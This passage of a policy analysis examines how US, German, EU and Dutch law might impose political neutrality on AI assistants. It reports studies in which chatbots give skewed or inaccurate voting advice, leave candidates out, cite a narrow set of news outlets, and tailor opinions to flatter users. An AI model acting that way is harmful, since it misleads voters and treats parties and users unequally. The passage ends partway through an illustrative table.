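Under Barrett's distinction, a company that deliberately trained its model to favour one party would have a strong claim to protection, because people chose the message. The claim would be weaker if the model had picked up the same lean from web text without anyone intending it. Awkwardly, a neutrality law might therefore be easiest to defend against the companies that had done the least to cause the slant.

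### Where the two cases stand

In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit returned the Texas case to the trial court, which must establish how platforms' algorithms, automated tools and human reviewers work. The plaintiffs, NetChoice and CCIA, also began to challenge the law as it applies to their members' websites. Their *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) names eight services, including Facebook, Reddit, X and YouTube. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing at the end of November 2025. The law, House Bill 20, has been in force only briefly. An appeals court let it take effect in May 2022, but the Supreme Court blocked it again within three weeks, and NetChoice says the 2024 decision left the injunctions in place.

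The Florida case is going to trial. In its *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida denied both sides' requests to decide the main claims without a trial. The judge thought many applications of the Florida law were unconstitutional, but found that the evidence did not yet establish whether the entire law should be struck down.

Florida had argued that algorithms, not people, choose what users see. The judge replied that people write the standards and build the algorithms that apply them, so the First Amendment covers "mixed curation", in which human judgment and AI both play a part. An assistant's developer could make a similar argument about the assistant's written principles and post-training. But the judge added that a platform's use of such technology could still affect how much regulation the Constitution allows.

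The judge also doubted that Florida's requirement to treat users consistently was clear enough to enforce. He wrote that consistency is often "in the eye of the beholder", and that a platform should not face severe penalties because a jury later thinks two decisions did not match. This problem would be worse for an assistant, which can give the same person different answers to the same question.

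Another Florida provision bars platforms from giving posts by or about candidates more or less prominence than other posts. The judge called compliance "literally impossible", because any post in a feed must come above or below another. An assistant faces the same problem when it writes a reading list, because some article has to come first.

### Why House Bill 20 does not cover assistants as written

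House Bill 20 applies to a website or app with more than 50 million monthly U.S. users that lets users communicate with one another "for the primary purpose of posting" information, comments, messages or images. ChatGPT and its rivals may have enough users, but a person who asks one of them about rent control is not posting anything for other users to read.

The law also excludes services that consist mainly of content the provider has "preselected". NetChoice and CCIA's *Plaintiffs' Brief Regarding Texas House Bill 20* (2025) argues that search engines fall outside the law for both reasons, and much of that argument would apply to assistants. The associations benefit from a narrow reading, because the law is easier to strike down if it covers little beyond the feeds the Supreme Court has already discussed. Texas's lawyer told the Court that he did not know whether the law reached beyond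 Facebook and YouTube.

Changing the definition would not be enough. House Bill 20 protects users' expression and their ability to receive the expression of "another person". When an assistant leaves out an argument, it often suppresses no other person's expression, because nobody has written the missing paragraph. The ban would fit better if a user pasted in her own op-ed and asked for help with the grammar. An assistant that corrected drafts supporting a stricter abortion law but refused to correct drafts opposing one would be discriminating against a person's writing.

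Grok is a harder case because it also replies to users inside X, and the associations accept that the law covers X. If Grok answered only users with certain political views, someone could argue that X was denying other users equal access. The law's drafters were evidently thinking about posts, and no court seems to have decided the question.

Florida's definition is much broader. It includes any "information service" or "Internet search engine" that gives multiple users access to a server, if the provider is large enough. In its *Order Denying the Motions to Dismiss and to Compel Discovery* (2025), the Florida court considered whether the law covers only social media in the usual sense, and it confirmed in a 2026 order that it had adopted a broader reading. An assistant could therefore meet the definition, although most of the law's duties concern posts.

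### Three translations of the ban

A legislature that wanted a Texas-style law for assistants would have to decide whom the law protects, because with an assistant there may be no excluded speaker. It could turn the ban into a no-refusal rule, an equal-treatment rule or an opposing-views rule. These rules would have very different effects on the request for an op-ed about a stricter abortion law.

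A no-refusal rule would forbid an assistant to turn down a lawful request because of the viewpoint it asks for. An assistant that wrote an op-ed supporting a law, for example, would also have to write one opposing it. An inspector could request both and check whether the assistant refused either. But an assistant could agree to both and write one badly, so the rule would also have to cover quality, and the inspector would have to judge which op-ed was more persuasive.

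The company could avoid this by refusing to write about abortion at all. Texas's reading of its law would permit that, since the company would be blocking a category of content. Users on both sides would then lose a service because of the rule.

The no-refusal rule would also force companies to produce material that most of them find repugnant. An assistant that wrote an op-ed against racial segregation would also have to write a polished defence of segregation if asked. House Bill 20 places a similar requirement on platforms, but only for posts that other people have already written. A legislature could try to exempt racist op-eds, but the exemption would itself discriminate by viewpoint, which the First Amendment forbids most firmly.

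Supporters of a no-refusal rule could answer that readers attribute the op-ed to the user who signs it, so the company is no more its author than the maker of a word processor would be. That argument is reasonable about who takes responsibility for the text but less convincing about who composes it. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites expressing a message she rejected, even though customers would have commissioned them. An AI company would argue that writing op-eds to order is similar, although no employee writes them.

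An equal-treatment rule would require an assistant to treat different users equally, but not different requests. Suppose two users ask for the same op-ed in favour of the stricter law, and one has mentioned volunteering for the Democrats and the other for the Republicans. The assistant should help both equally well. An inspector would check this by changing only what the user had revealed. Because answers vary by chance, the inspector would need to repeat the test many times and compare the two groups of answers.

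Timoneda's experiment, which varied users' political identities in this way, shows why the wording of the rule would matter. Claude took a position on abortion more often for strongly conservative users than for others. Whether this treated anyone worse, and whom, depends on whether a direct opinion from an assistant is a benefit. GPT-5.5 shifted its opinion towards each user's, so it treated users differently but none of them worse by their own standards.

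House Bill 20 would probably permit an assistant to flatter users by tailoring its answers to their views. NetChoice and CCIA argue that showing users what matches their preferences does not count as censorship under the law. A rule against all tailoring would prohibit this flattery, but it would also prohibit help that users want, such as an op-ed that matches the tone of their earlier writing. A rule against giving one group of users worse service is easier to defend. It would prohibit an assistant from refusing that group more often or giving them weaker drafts, and leave flattery to some other law.

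This translation has the best chance of the three of surviving a First Amendment challenge. It resembles a telephone company's duty to serve every customer, and the AI company could still choose which op-eds it is willing to write. The designer in *303 Creative* made a similar distinction when she said that she would work for gay customers but would not create a particular message. The purpose of equal treatment also does not depend on correcting the balance of public debate. The Florida judge's doubts about consistency would still apply, but a legislature could reduce them by penalising only a persistent pattern across many tests.

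Under an opposing-views rule, an assistant asked to write an op-ed for a stricter abortion law would have to include the case against it, which the user would have to delete before sending the piece to a newspaper. Anthropic already chooses to instruct Claude to end such pieces with opposing perspectives, but the rule would make this a legal requirement.

An opposing-views rule goes well beyond House Bill 20, which never requires a platform to find or write a missing argument. It is closer to a state order that the Supreme Court rejected in 1986. A California utility enclosed a newsletter about energy policy with its bills, and the state ordered it to include material from a consumer group that disagreed. The Court held that the public's interest in hearing more views could not justify making the company carry speech it opposed. The consumer group at least wrote its own material, whereas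 under an opposing-views rule the company's model would have to write the rebuttal and an official would have to decide whether it was good enough.

The rule could also conflict with House Bill 20, which the Supreme Court read as forbidding platforms from labeling posts because of their viewpoint. An assistant that added a rebuttal only to op-eds against the stricter law would be discriminating in the same way, so it would have to add rebuttals to op-eds on both sides.

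### Whether an assistant's output is speech

All of this assumes that the First Amendment protects an assistant's answers. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closest to testing that assumption. After her 14-year-old son died by suicide, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. The company argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots had written. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbots' output was speech, because the company had not explained why words assembled by a language model should count as speech.

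The parties settled in 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Even so, it would offer supporters of neutrality duties only limited help. Those duties concern the ideas an app expresses, and Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

If the company is the speaker, as Barthold of TechFreedom argues, the no-refusal and opposing-views rules would probably not survive a legal challenge, because each would make the company produce text it has chosen not to produce. The equal-treatment rule might survive, since it would let the company decide what to say as long as it said the same thing to everyone. Barthold's side could object that speakers are normally free to adapt a message to their audience.

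In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson think that a program's creators may have rights in its output, but that its users' rights are probably more important. Users have a right to read what an assistant writes and to use it to create speech of their own. The Supreme Court has protected readers even where the author's own rights were in doubt. In 1965 it struck down a law under which the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it in writing. Sunstein also gives weight to users' rights.

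If only users' rights counted, a no-refusal rule would be the easiest to defend, because it takes nothing from users and lets them obtain more. An equal-treatment rule would also be allowed. A rule requiring opposing views in op-eds would be harder to defend, because the user is the author and the state would be adding an unwanted rebuttal to her text. However, users' rights restrain the government and do not entitle anyone to an op-ed from a private company. If the company also has speech rights, *Moody* suggests that the state cannot override them just to give the public a wider range of views.

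Others deny that the output is protected speech at all. Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that it is not the developers' expression, because they do not know or intend the particular things their models will write. This is persuasive for an unexpected answer on an obscure subject, but less so for an answer about abortion, where a company may have written instructions on how to respond and trained the model to follow them. Thayer's view that chatbots are weakly protected services would also give legislatures more room to regulate.

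If Salib is right, a company would have no speech rights of its own with which to challenge any of the three translations. The laws would still have to be clear enough for companies to follow, and users could still object on their own behalf. The person who asked for the op-ed, for example, plans to publish it as her own speech, however the law classifies the model's output.

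## Germany's rule against discriminating between news sources, applied to AI answers

Germany's neutrality rule concerns sources, not opinions. The Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among the sixteen federal states, bars large search engines and similar services from discriminating against journalism. In July 2026 the state media authorities first applied it to AI answers, in decisions against Google and Perplexity, an AI search company.

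### What sections 91 to 94 require

The treaty (*Medienstaatsvertrag*, 2020) applies these rules to "media intermediaries", online services that gather, select and present other people's journalism to the public without combining it into a package of their own. Search engines and social networks are the usual examples. Section 91 exempts services with fewer than a million monthly users in Germany and those that specialise in goods and services, such as shopping sites.

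Section 93 requires an intermediary to publish the criteria that decide whether content gets onto its service and stays there. It must also publish the main criteria for selecting and presenting content, the weight of each, and a plain-language explanation of how its algorithms work. Etteldorf (2025), in *Statute on the regulation of media intermediaries comes into force*, reports that more detailed rules on transparency and discrimination took effect in January 2025.

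Section 94 forbids an intermediary from discriminating against journalistic offerings whose visibility it influences especially strongly. An intermediary discriminates if it systematically departs from its published criteria, for or against an outlet, without an objective reason, or if the criteria themselves systematically and unfairly hinder some outlets. For example, a search engine breaks the first prohibition if its published criteria for ranking news are relevance and freshness but it secretly pushes one regional paper down the page. It probably breaks the second if its published criteria put its owner's newspapers first.

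Normally only the affected outlet can complain, although the authorities may act on their own in obvious cases. A reader who thinks the results lean left has no claim. The treaty also does not guarantee any outlet a place, unlike American must-carry rules, which guarantee local stations a place on cable.

Rules of this kind are part of a longer debate about search neutrality, the principle that a search engine should rank sites on their merits and not favour its own services or partners. James Grimmelmann, an American law professor, objected in 2010 that no ranking can be neutral between sites, because the purpose of a search engine is to prefer some to others. His objection applies to the second prohibition in section 94, since a regulator has to decide which hindrances are unfair, but largely not to the first, which holds a company to criteria it wrote.

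### Google's health boxes

In November 2020, a few days after the treaty took effect, Google began showing prominent boxes of medical information in its German search results. The text came from gesund.bund.de, the Federal Health Ministry's portal, under an arrangement between the ministry and Google. *Court prohibits cooperation between Google and Federal Ministry of Health*, an analysis by the search-tracking company SISTRIX, found that the arrangement covered 2,184 of the million keywords SISTRIX checked. People searched for those keywords about 24 million times a month.

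NetDoktor, a rival health website, sued over the boxes under competition law, and LG München I, a Munich court, prohibited them in its *Endurteil v. 10.02.2021* (2021). Another rival, the publisher of the health magazine *Apotheken Umschau*, complained to the media authorities under section 94, and the authority for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein (MA HSH) opened its own case. The Commission for Licensing and Supervision (ZAK), in which the fourteen media authorities decide such cases together, ruled on both in June 2021. It announced in *Neue Vorschriften zur Diskriminierungsfreiheit* (2021) that the arrangement had unfairly hindered other providers of journalism. Google had already removed the boxes because of the Munich ruling, so ZAK recorded the breach but issued no prohibition.

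Thomas Fuchs, who directed MA HSH at the time, explained the reasoning in a lecture. The boxes made sites such as netdoktor.de less noticeable, which was enough to count as hindering them. To decide whether the hindrance was unfair, the authorities weighed Google's legitimate interest in developing its search engine against other health publishers' need for income and the treaty's aim of protecting diversity of opinion. They also considered whether the ministry had gone beyond what a government may do to inform the public. Google's power over visibility was not in dispute. According to the law firm Hausfeld's translation of the Munich judgment, Google's share of German searches had been over 90 per cent for more than ten years.

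Nobody had to show that the ministry's pages were wrong or politically slanted. An exclusive arrangement can count as discrimination even if relying on official information looks like the safest course for an assistant. The Munich order covers only boxes that a prior arrangement reserved for the ministry, so Google could still show a ministry page that came first under criteria open to everyone.

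### The 2026 decisions on AI answers

The authorities prepared for the AI cases with two expert reports. In the first, Lewandowski (2025), an information scientist, examined how AI answers affect diversity of opinion. According to MA HSH's *Bericht 2025*, he concluded that the answers are texts in their own right that compete with ordinary search results and make them less visible by taking the top of the page.

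The second report, a legal opinion by Oster and Busch (2026) titled *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, divides an AI search result into two parts. The prose is normally the provider's own content, because the model condenses, mixes and rewords its sources. The linked pages are still other people's content, so sections 93 and 94 apply to how the provider selects and places the links.

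ZAK adopted much the same division on 14 July 2026. According to Reuters' *German media regulator says Google's AI Overviews subject to German media law*, ZAK believes that AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, unfairly disadvantage other media by making the lists of links less visible. ZAK also said that chatbots such as Perplexity could count as intermediaries because they affect which news people find when they present links with their answers.

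Accounts differ on whether the regulators found that Perplexity had discriminated. According to The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law*, they found that only Google had, and faulted Perplexity for missing transparency information and having no designated representative in Germany. Hartung writes in *Auch die KI hat ihre Grenzen* that both companies broke the ban on discrimination. The Decoder's version is more likely, since Reuters also connects the complaint about hidden links only with Google. The decisions were enforceable immediately, and Google said it would appeal.

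In the discrimination finding against Google, ZAK objected that the company had placed its own text above everyone else's links. It did not object that AI Overviews favour some newspapers over others, and a summary that cited every German daily equally often would still push the links down the page. Moving the links up might not help publishers much. The Decoder points to studies in which users rarely clicked on a source once they felt they had their answer, although Google disputes those studies.

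The decisions also stretch the treaty's definition of an intermediary, which excludes services that combine other people's journalism into their own package. Google could argue that an AI answer does that. The regulators' best reply is that the links to sources remain separate even if the text merges their content. Wolfgang Schulz, who directs the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, considers the existing legal categories insufficient, according to the institute's *Where Search and AI Converge—and the Media Might Fall Silent* (2026). Oster and Busch want the states to create a separate category for AI search engines. Providers' duties would include naming and linking sources, disclosing how they select them, and treating journalistic outlets without discrimination.

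### What EU law adds

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, covers a service's use of sources as a whole. Search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks they create, including risks to media pluralism, and take steps to reduce them. Outside auditors check whether they comply, and the European Commission can fine them. In principle, this could address a pattern that no single publisher could prove, such as an assistant that relies on the same five outlets for every political subject. But the act sets no standard for how varied the sources must be.

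These duties begin only when the Commission designates a service as very large. By the start of 2026, it had designated Google Search and Microsoft's Bing but no stand-alone assistant. It was considering designating ChatGPT, whose search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU by OpenAI's count. Oster and Busch think that an assistant can qualify as a search engine under the act if it searches the web and returns links. Google's AI Overviews are already part of a designated service. *German media groups file complaint against Google AI Overviews* (Brooker, 2025) describes a complaint to Germany's Federal Network Agency alleging that AI Overviews violate the act.

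Article 18 of the *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) protects media companies that declare themselves to a very large platform and meet conditions such as editorial independence. Before the platform suspends their content or makes it less visible for breaking its terms, it must give reasons and normally allow 24 hours for a reply. The article covers platforms but not search engines. Even if it covered assistants, it would not help a newspaper that an assistant failed to cite, because it applies only when a platform restricts content for breaking its terms.

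The Digital Markets Act contains a stricter kind of search neutrality, since it forbids Google from ranking its own services above those of competitors. Oster and Busch regard it as an important tool but no substitute for media law, which aims at diversity. Google could rank newspapers fairly against its own products and still prominently show only newspapers that share one outlook.

EU law may also weaken the German rule. According to a legal opinion summarised by die medienanstalten (2026), the joint organisation of the German authorities, countries may still protect media diversity but have much less freedom in how they do it. One reason is the country-of-origin principle, under which an online company answers mainly to the EU country where it is established (Ireland, in Google's case).

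### Which outlets AI search cites

A publisher that suspects discrimination would need evidence of what assistants cite. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, the largest audit to date, examined more than 366,000 citations in about 65,000 answers from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models. Only 9 per cent of the citations led to news outlets. Those citations were concentrated among a small number of outlets and leaned clearly liberal, although the models rarely cited low-credibility sites.

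The audit scored an outlet's lean by the politics of the people who share its links on social media. This method is practical for thousands of sites, but it measures the outlet's audience, not the cited article. A plain report on a Senate vote counts as liberal if mostly liberals share the newspaper's links. The lean of the citations also has no obvious baseline, since liberal outlets may have published more of the relevant articles.

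In January 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, published a smaller audit that named outlets. It put 100 news questions to four AI tools and examined more than 2,500 links. ChatGPT used the *Guardian* in nearly 60 per cent of its answers, while the *Telegraph*, GB News, the *Sun* and the *Daily Mail* each appeared in fewer than 4 per cent. The BBC, which blocks the companies' crawlers, did not appear in any of ChatGPT's answers. A gap this large could come from a publisher's own decision, the search index or the model, and the German rule would treat each cause differently.

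In *Künstliche Intelligenz und (Un-)Sichtbarkeit des Journalismus*, Vogler, Udris and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT and Perplexity about current events and counted how often the answers used journalistic sources. This measure is closer to the treaty's concern than political lean, which section 94 does not protect. To prove discrimination between outlets, an audit would also have to compare each outlet's citations with those expected under the provider's published criteria.

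### A reading list for the immigration bill

The German rule fits the request "What should I read about the immigration bill?" better than it fits the other test requests, because the answer is a list of links to other people's work. By ZAK's reasoning, an assistant with enough German users acts as an intermediary when it supplies that list.

Suppose the assistant's provider announces that it selects articles for relevance, recency and original reporting, but the assistant leaves out a conservative weekly's new investigation of the bill. An inspector could ask for the list several hundred times in different words, then check whether similar articles from other outlets appear. One omission would prove little, because an assistant's answers vary and, under the treaty, the departure from the announced criteria must be systematic. If the weekly were missing every time, the provider would have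 to give an objective reason, such as a paywall that its search tool cannot get past.

The provider would not have to balance the list politically. Five articles from left-leaning newspapers would comply if they ranked highest under fair criteria the provider had published. A provider that wanted equal numbers from left and right could make balance one of those criteria, but a newspaper whose article lost its place to a weaker one from the other side might then complain of unfair hindrance. Recommendations from die medienanstalten (2026) suggest that a positive duty could supplement the ban on discrimination. Such a duty could require variety in the list, and someone would have to decide which differences between outlets count.

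The health-box decision applies most directly if the interior ministry has a page explaining its own bill. The assistant may include that page, and probably should for the text of the bill. But an agreement to put the ministry's explanation first whenever anyone asks about immigration would repeat what Google did in 2020, on a subject where the government has a political interest in the answer.

### Answers that blend their sources

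Many answers list no sources. An assistant may read eight articles about the bill and write three paragraphs without naming any of them. If only links count as presenting other people's journalism, section 94 may not apply to such an answer. The provider would still be liable for false statements in its own text, but it would not have to treat the eight newspapers equally. A company could then avoid part of the rule by removing its links, which would leave publishers worse off. Oster and Busch propose a duty to name and link sources, which would prevent this.

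Naming the sources would not make an answer fair to them, because an assistant can use a newspaper's article and still leave out many of its facts, as Lai and colleagues' models did. Citations can also be wrong. In 2025, journalists checked about 3,000 answers from four assistants for the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, and found serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent.

Section 93 is hard to satisfy for a different reason, which is that a provider can describe how its search tool ranks pages but cannot say as confidently how much weight the model gives each page when it writes. An honest disclosure would explain the search step in detail and admit that the provider understands the writing step less well. That may satisfy a duty to explain the main criteria, but it gives an inspector little to check the finished answer against.

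### Licensing deals

AI companies pay some publishers for the right to use their articles, and these deals can affect which outlets an assistant cites. OpenAI has a deal with the *Guardian*, which was ChatGPT's most frequent source in the British audit. The deal cannot fully explain why ChatGPT cited the *Guardian* most, because Google's Gemini also cited it most, in about half of its answers.

If a licence improves an outlet's chances, section 93 requires the provider to disclose this. It is less clear whether the preference is also unfair under section 94. The nearest precedent concerns Google News Showcase, a service that displays articles from participating publishers. Four regional publishers that did not take part feared that Google would build Showcase into its search results and favour the participants. ZAK dismissed their complaints in 2021 because the publishers had not actively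 tried to join and Google had no duty to invite them. It also thought Showcase was more of a media platform than an intermediary, so section 94 did not apply. A newspaper that had asked an AI company for a licence and been refused would have a stronger case.

Copyright law may make such deals more common. *EuGH-Gutachten*, a report in the Swiss trade magazine *persoenlich.com*, describes an opinion in which an Advocate General advises the EU's highest court that chatbots such as Gemini can infringe press publishers' rights. If the court agrees, the lack of a licence would be a good reason not to reproduce a newspaper's article in an answer. It would do little to justify leaving the newspaper off a reading list, because the assistant can recommend an article and link to it without copying it.

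## Voting advice by machine: the German Wahl-O-Mat ruling and the Dutch chatbot test

Germany's media treaty protects publishers from services that hide their work. A voting advice tool can harm political parties in a similar way if it hides some of them from users. A German court dealt with this problem in 2019 in a case about the Wahl-O-Mat, an online questionnaire, and in 2025 a Dutch regulator found a worse version of it in chatbots.

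### The Wahl-O-Mat and its eight parties

The Wahl-O-Mat is a free website run by the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung (bpb), Germany's federal agency for civic education. Before an election, users mark a few dozen political statements as "agree", "disagree" or "neutral", and the parties have already done the same. The tool gives a party two points where its answer matches the user's, one where only one of them is neutral and none where they are opposed, then converts the total into a percentage.

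About 40 German parties stood in the European election of May 2019, but Wahl-O-Mat users could compare their answers with only eight at once, as Ddorf-Aktuell's *Düsseldorf* explains. They had to choose the eight themselves. Users who had never heard of Volt Deutschland, a small pro-European party, had little reason to choose it and might never learn that it was their closest match. Volt sued the agency that runs the Wahl-O-Mat.

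On 20 May, six days before the election, the administrative court in Cologne barred the agency from offering the tool in that form. According to DW's *German court bans popular voting advice app* (2019), the court held that the limit disadvantaged smaller and less familiar parties and so violated their constitutional right to equal opportunities. Bäcker's *Parteienrecht im Spiegel der Rechtsprechung* (2021) traces the equal treatment of parties to Article 21 of Germany's constitution and section 5 of its Political Parties Act.

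The two sides soon settled, and the tool went back online before the vote. In its *Auskunft nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)* (2019), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung reported that it had committed to changing the comparison and that the proceedings had cost about €4,800. It defended the old limit as part of a sequence of steps, developed over years, that was meant to make users think about the parties instead of simply receiving a recommendation. Later versions let users compare every participating party.

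The agency had an educational reason for the limit and no apparent wish to harm Volt. The tool breached the duty because of how many results it displayed, even if every percentage was correct. An assistant that names the "top three" parties makes a similar choice, and its users, unlike the Wahl-O-Mat's, don't pick which parties are considered.

The order is a limited precedent because it was provisional and the settlement meant that no higher court tested its reasoning. The order also bound a state agency, so it would matter most if a government replaced the Wahl-O-Mat with its own chatbot.

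### The Dutch test

Before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tested chatbots as voting aids. It created fictitious voters with opinions typical of each party in parliament and gave their profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. It then compared the chatbots' advice with the results from two established questionnaires, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. (The Wahl-O-Mat began as an adaptation of StemWijzer.) Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) report 200 profiles per party in *Fact check*, but Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500, which would be 100 for each of the fifteen parties. It adds that the chatbots had to name the three best matches.

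The chatbots' first choice was one of the same two parties in more than 56 per cent of cases, and in over 80 per cent for one chatbot, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports 30 per cent for the far-right Freedom Party (PVV) and 25 per cent for the alliance of the Greens and Labour (GroenLinks-PvdA). The liberal parties D66 and VVD came first much less often. The Christian Democrats and the farmers' party BBB almost never did, even for profiles that matched their positions.

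Whether 56 per cent is too high depends on what the advice should have looked like. With the same number of profiles for each of fifteen parties, two parties should have been the best match about 13 per cent of the time. The Star's *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) reports that polls put the two parties at 20 and 16 per cent, so advice that followed the parties' popularity would have put one of them first about 36 per cent of the time. The chatbots' 56 per cent is higher than both figures. D66, which the chatbots seldom put first, won the most votes.

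A test for left-right bias might have missed this pattern, because the two favoured parties stand on opposite sides and received similar shares. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, said that one party on each side had received recommendations that should have gone to its neighbours. He suggested that a language model treats the best-known party in a user's part of the spectrum as a safe choice and has trouble telling similar parties apart. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, although it is a young right-wing party with relatively little media coverage. And when testers supplied a smaller party's own platform, the chatbots still sometimes recommended one of the two big parties, so missing information can't be the whole cause.

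The AP repeated the test before the March 2026 municipal elections, in which many parties stand in only one town. Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a post on a software company's blog, reports that five chatbots named a specific local party in less than 1 per cent of their recommendations.

The regulator concluded that people should not use chatbots to choose a party, and van der Burgt wanted them to refuse such requests, as they do when someone asks how to make a weapon. But in March 2026 the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, told parliament that no Dutch authority had the power to act against unreliable AI voting aids, as Bikker and Heerma's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)* (2026) records. He was answering parliamentary questions that followed local news reports about AI voting sites recommending parties that were not standing. One of the sites, keus.nl, ran on Claude, and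 its creator took it offline.

Heerma attributed the lack of rules to the Dutch government's duty to be neutral in elections, which had led it to stay out of voting aids altogether. Germany follows a similar principle, but there the state runs the main voting aid and courts make it treat the parties equally. Heerma also pointed to the EU's AI Act, which classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk and sets stricter requirements for them. Because the category depends on a system's intended purpose, it fits a site like keus.nl better than a general assistant that is sometimes asked about parties. In July, the interior ministry's *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026) said that more voters had been using AI voting aids and that the government was still studying what its role should be.

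### Wrong answers and slanted answers

Several groups tested assistants before the US midterm elections of November 2026, mostly for accuracy. Errors about deadlines and polling places can stop people from casting a valid vote, but they are evidence of political bias only if they affect one side more than the other.

The largest test covered seven products and more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9 per cent of a sample of October's answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and that 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On these questions, Claude gave inaccurate or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. NPR covered the findings that November in *AI chatbots are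 becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit behind the test replied that the ordinary web version had given comparable results.

Other testers got different error rates, partly because they counted different things. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 29 per cent of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, but 6 per cent were inaccurate. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI in which 90 per cent of election answers "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection" and about 36 per cent contained a factual error. A law could not use the 90 per cent figure to enforce neutrality, because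 a perfectly balanced answer with one bad source counts as a failure.

An answer can also be unfair to candidates without containing errors. CyberScoop describes tests of two models in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan that found no errors in 2026. Yet when testers asked ChatGPT who was running in the primaries for governor, its list was incomplete 88.9 per cent of the time. This is the same problem as with the Wahl-O-Mat, and users are not told that candidates are missing.

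There is less evidence of a consistent partisan slant. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study in which chatbots refused to endorse candidates but gave better descriptions of a candidate's platform when the candidate had more useful material online, which favours well-organised campaigns of either party. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that MIT researchers tracking answers to different kinds of voters thought it too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias.

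Gardner found that the assistants failed to answer 32 per cent of voting questions in Spanish, against 14 per cent of the same questions in English. This finding lies between error and unequal treatment. Showing that Spanish speakers got worse service does not require deciding which opinions deserve more space.

### Whether a conversation changes votes

The case for regulating slant is much stronger if slanted answers change what people think. Experiments show that chatbots can persuade people when told to, but results conflict for chatbots not told to take a side.

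The largest of them is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), with nearly 77,000 British participants across three studies. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a model for two to ten turns. In the first study, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 percentage points (41 per cent) further than a 200-word message by the same model. The conversation's total effect was therefore about 10 points. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of that effect remained.

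People's minds are harder to change on immigration, but the effect lasted there too. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 5,198 people to chatbots, to human-made persuasion such as a video, or to a placebo. Compared with the placebo, the chatbot moved attitudes by 0.36 points on the study's scale immediately and by 0.21 points, more than half the initial effect, after five weeks.

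The chatbots in both experiments were trying to persuade, unlike an ordinary assistant with a mild lean. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested both kinds. Overall, people who discussed a topic with a model were 3.5 percentage points more likely to end up on its side than people who had no conversation. The effect was large when the researchers had told the model to argue for a position. When the model merely discussed the topic, the researchers found no effect, and their margin of error excluded even the smallest shift they had decided in advance would matter.

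*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) reports a conflicting result. In its experiment, 935 registered American voters discussed Joe Biden and Donald Trump with one of three models that had not been instructed to favour either man. The models presented Biden more favourably, and his lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points. The two results may differ because one study asked about issues and the other about candidates, or because the models of early 2024 were more openly slanted. The later study is better evidence about slant on issues, but it does not rule out an effect on a choice between two people.

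All these participants had agreed to talk politics with a machine. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that outside an experiment it would be very hard to get people even to engage with a campaign's chatbot. That is a good reason to worry less about campaign bots, but it applies less to general assistants, which people already consult by choice. Anchor Change reports that one in five British adults used an AI chatbot or search service to look for information about the country's 2026 elections.

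This evidence supports a rule against deliberate steering more strongly than a rule against every measurable lean. But the experiments mostly measured what happens when a model argues with someone. A person who asks "Which party should I vote for?" wants a recommendation and may well follow it without any argument. Persuasion research is therefore of little use for estimating how many votes would change if the assistant named the wrong party.

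### Four ways to answer "Which party should I vote for?"

Suppose four parties are standing, and 100 people describe their views to an assistant and then ask it this question. The assistant makes the mistake the AP found and advises most supporters of each small party to vote for the larger party closest to it in views.

| Party | Users it fits best | Users advised to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Large left-wing party | 35 | 47 |
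| Small left-wing party | 15 | 3 |
| Small right-wing party | 15 | 3 |
| Large right-wing party | 35 | 47 |

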